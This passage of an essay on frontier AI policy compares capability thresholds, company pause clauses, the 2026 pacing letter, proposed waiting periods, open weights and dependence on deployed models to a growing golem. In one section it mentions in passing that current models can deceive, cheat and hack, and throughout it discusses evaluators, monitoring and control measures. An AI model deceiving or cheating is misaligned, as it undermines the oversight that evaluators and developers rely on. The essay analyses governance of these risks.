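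In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support a confident figure. It also extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. Both reasons are sensible, but a rabbi who made the same changes would measure his golem less often and no longer know how much warning he had.

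Another threshold, for models that speed up AI research, was harder to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Under the current definition, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Doubling the earlier rate of progress also counts, if AI is plausibly the reason. This means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

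The interval around METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up includes values above and below that threshold. The two measures differ, because METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, while the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Still, a company could cross this threshold without anyone being able to say on which day, whereas Arnold's rabbi knew when he could no longer reach high enough.

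### What the policies say about rivals

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

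Some promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. They apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's protections are at least as good as theirs |
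| A rival is close behind and can't make that argument | No promised delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the race that people worry about, which is a realistic possibility. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

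OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development too for models at the "Critical" level. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), which uses "critical capability levels", the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

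These clauses are honest, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is not worth much. But they allow two stable outcomes. Each company has to be careful if all the others are, but if none are, they can all carry on without breaking their own policies.

In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley puts numbers on the case against a lab stopping alone. If a lab thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it gets there first, but only 60 per cent if a rival does, stopping would seem to lower the chance of a good outcome. But every lab that thinks itself the most careful can make the same calculation, and they can't all be right. The calculation also leaves out how the lab's own speed affects everyone else's. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

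### Has a threshold delayed a model?

The clearest delays came in November 2026, and no published threshold automatically triggered any of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for catching misuse did not meet the standard it thought stronger models required. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

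In a third delay, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. In the essay, the six weeks refer to pre-training, though Johnson's headline makes them sound like a delay to a finished model.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Arnold's households likewise acted when a golem had become too big for comfort, before it had hurt anyone. It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway, which an outsider can't tell. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues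 meanwhile, though he suspects that his model slightly understates the effect.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment and security work. That move is probably more expensive than the six-week pause and harder to fake.

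### The letter, the essays and the accord

The public campaign to slow down began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives an early count of signatures, and Willison later found 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

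The letter, which SmarterX reproduces, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted these tools to exist before anyone had to use them. This is less than some reports suggested. CNN, for example, described the letter as urging the government to slow AI development. Even the narrower request divided Meta, whose chief AI scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

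Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about how a dangerous model goes wrong. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers would have something to study during a pause. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and holding talks with authoritarian governments. He notes that some of the coordination would be legally difficult without government help. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

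David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, answered that the labs were the frontier and should slow down if they wanted to. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes him as saying that they should "stop pretending" they needed permission. He is right that no law stops a single company from slowing down. But the labs' policies leave open the case where one company slows down alone, and his answer doesn't address the other five.

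On 29 September several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deadlines followed in December. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern who inspects the golem, and none sets a height at which anyone has to stop it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

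Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also have to submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block training or release, and would do so when a model reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. During a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to make future models more capable.

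OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people, and they want labs to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This warning comes closer than anything else in these documents to Arnold's story, in which the golem obeys every order but the rabbi still can't reach its forehead.

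### How far the trend moves during a wait

At a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) in *d* days.

| Wait | Growth over that time | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | about 30 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | about 35 hours |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | about 40 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | about 48 hours |

This is how far the trend moves while a company waits, but the wait would prevent less progress than that, because the company could go on doing research with its older models and use the new one for safety work. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 60- to 90-day wait for every new model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these are medians of very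 wide ranges.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects this would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up, and he thinks the practice is useful in itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scornfully compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85.

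The metaphor fits if nobody can see the edge at all. But if evaluators can see a little way ahead, waiting gives them time to examine each model before it helps build the next one, a benefit the delay figures leave out. Fourteen days is short for that, and a company that finds a problem on day 13 has one day to decide how to respond.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about other countries. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. On the same trend, that lead corresponds to a factor of about 3 to 10 in time horizon, and the United States could use it up only once by slowing down. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal, resuming slowly only if China refused. Amodei thinks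 a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not get ahead and that companies can build AI safely.

Amodei's plan is far too small if Lifland is right about the years, but it could be about the right size if the remaining safety problems mostly need months of careful engineering. Nobody has shown which is true, and that question matters more than the choice between 60 days and 90.

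### Who pays for the rules

Sacks objects that the November plan amounts to "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company helps to write rules that it can afford and its challengers can't. Audits and risk assessments are, in the words that VandeHei and Allen quote, "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". To take invented figures, a compliance bill of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up that takes in $10 million.

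In October he had made a related complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more small companies, just as a rule for golems above a fixed height would cover more of them as they grew.

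The objection is much weaker against the waiting period. That rule most burdens whichever company has just trained the strongest model and doesn't affect a start-up far from the frontier, so an incumbent trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose it. Anthropic's rivals could also benefit from its 14-day wait now, since none of them has to wait. Even if Anthropic's motives were entirely selfish, outside testing could still be a good idea. The objection is a good reason to set the fixed costs and the compute threshold carefully.

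### Weights that nobody can call back

Sacks worries about the burden on small models, but some safety advocates worry about the models themselves, especially those anyone can download and alter.

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse a request or change the safeguards overnight. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company has published, so anyone with the file can copy it, run it offline, and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The publisher cannot find or erase the other copies. It is as if the household had sent out a thousand identical golems, each with its own aleph to erase.

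A capability threshold can therefore protect people from an open-weight model only if the developer applies it before publication. This is difficult because a test on the day of release measures the golem's height only at that point, and other people can then make the model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to think.

Other developers' caution also achieves less once the weights of a strong model are public. If an American company withholds a dangerous ability, and a developer six to twelve months behind publishes a model that has it, the company has delayed public access to that ability by six to twelve months. That may be enough time to repair some software, but probably not to prepare for a new kind of biological weapon.

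Supporters of open weights have a real case. Days before the pacing letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that presented openness as the path to safety. Anthropic did not sign, though Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Inspection is a form of reach, and anyone can inspect published weights, while outsiders see a closed model only as far as its owner allows. Publishing the weights lets many more people examine a model but gives up the power to stop it. That looks like a good trade-off for a model that can do little harm, but a bad one for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, since the examiners might find the danger and be unable to do anything about it.

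### The clay that falls on the users

Arnold's rabbi finally reached the letter, but the golem had grown so heavy that it crushed him. People's reliance on an AI system is comparable to that weight. A developer may be able to switch a model off at any moment, but so many people may depend on it that doing so would cause too much damage.

OpenAI found this out on a small scale in August 2025. When it released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the list of models users could choose. Many users objected immediately. Some had built their working routines around the old model, and others had grown attached to its warm manner and wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did.

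The episode shows how fast pressure to restart a system can build, and that it can come from people with no money at stake. It doesn't show that a company would give in to such pressure if a model were a real threat, because OpenAI had removed this one to simplify its product, not because it was dangerous. The loss was also mild, since everyone had a newer model to use instead.

OpenAI's second retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, in February 2026, was more encouraging. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Some of them protested, but the model stayed retired. Users had been given six months to move away from it, so far fewer still relied on it. Unlike a rabbi, who cannot make his golem lighter before he erases the letter, a developer can reduce people's reliance on a model before retiring it, though it wouldn't have time to do so in an emergency.

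The companies' own dependence on their models may be harder to end. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. If Anthropic had to shut Claude down because of a hidden fault, its engineers would have to look for the fault without the tool they use for most of their work. Shareholders depend on the models as well. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

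All this favours acting early, before people rely on a model for their work. Delaying a training run takes nothing away from the people who use current models, while withdrawing a model two years after its release could deprive its users of a great deal.

Having several developers makes the golem's clay lighter in one way, since withdrawing one model is less disruptive when its users can usually switch to another. But if a model is withdrawn for a fault that all the leading models share, the others should be withdrawn too, leaving users with nothing to switch to.

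### Makers who watch one another

Many developers can also check one another, a safeguard the rabbi in the legend lacked because he worked alone. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. When one model checks another, it is probably better for the two to come from different companies, because a supervisor from the same training process is more likely to have the same faults as the model it checks.

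Amodei claims competition can raise standards too. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but not the strategy. He thinks Anthropic's example draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety, and that the safety standard Anthropic treats as the top is still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being in first place, which weakens the argument for staying in front.

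Competition may quickly spread safety practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report, but leave out the more demanding one of delaying a model. In its policy, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match any rival's safety improvement that it could adopt at similar cost, but says it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Rivals also see only what a company releases, and the strongest models stay inside the company for their first weeks or months. Evaluators with employee-level access can see those models, and an organisation that worked inside several companies at once could compare them. It would still need permission to publish what it saw, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's October report suggest that companies will often refuse.
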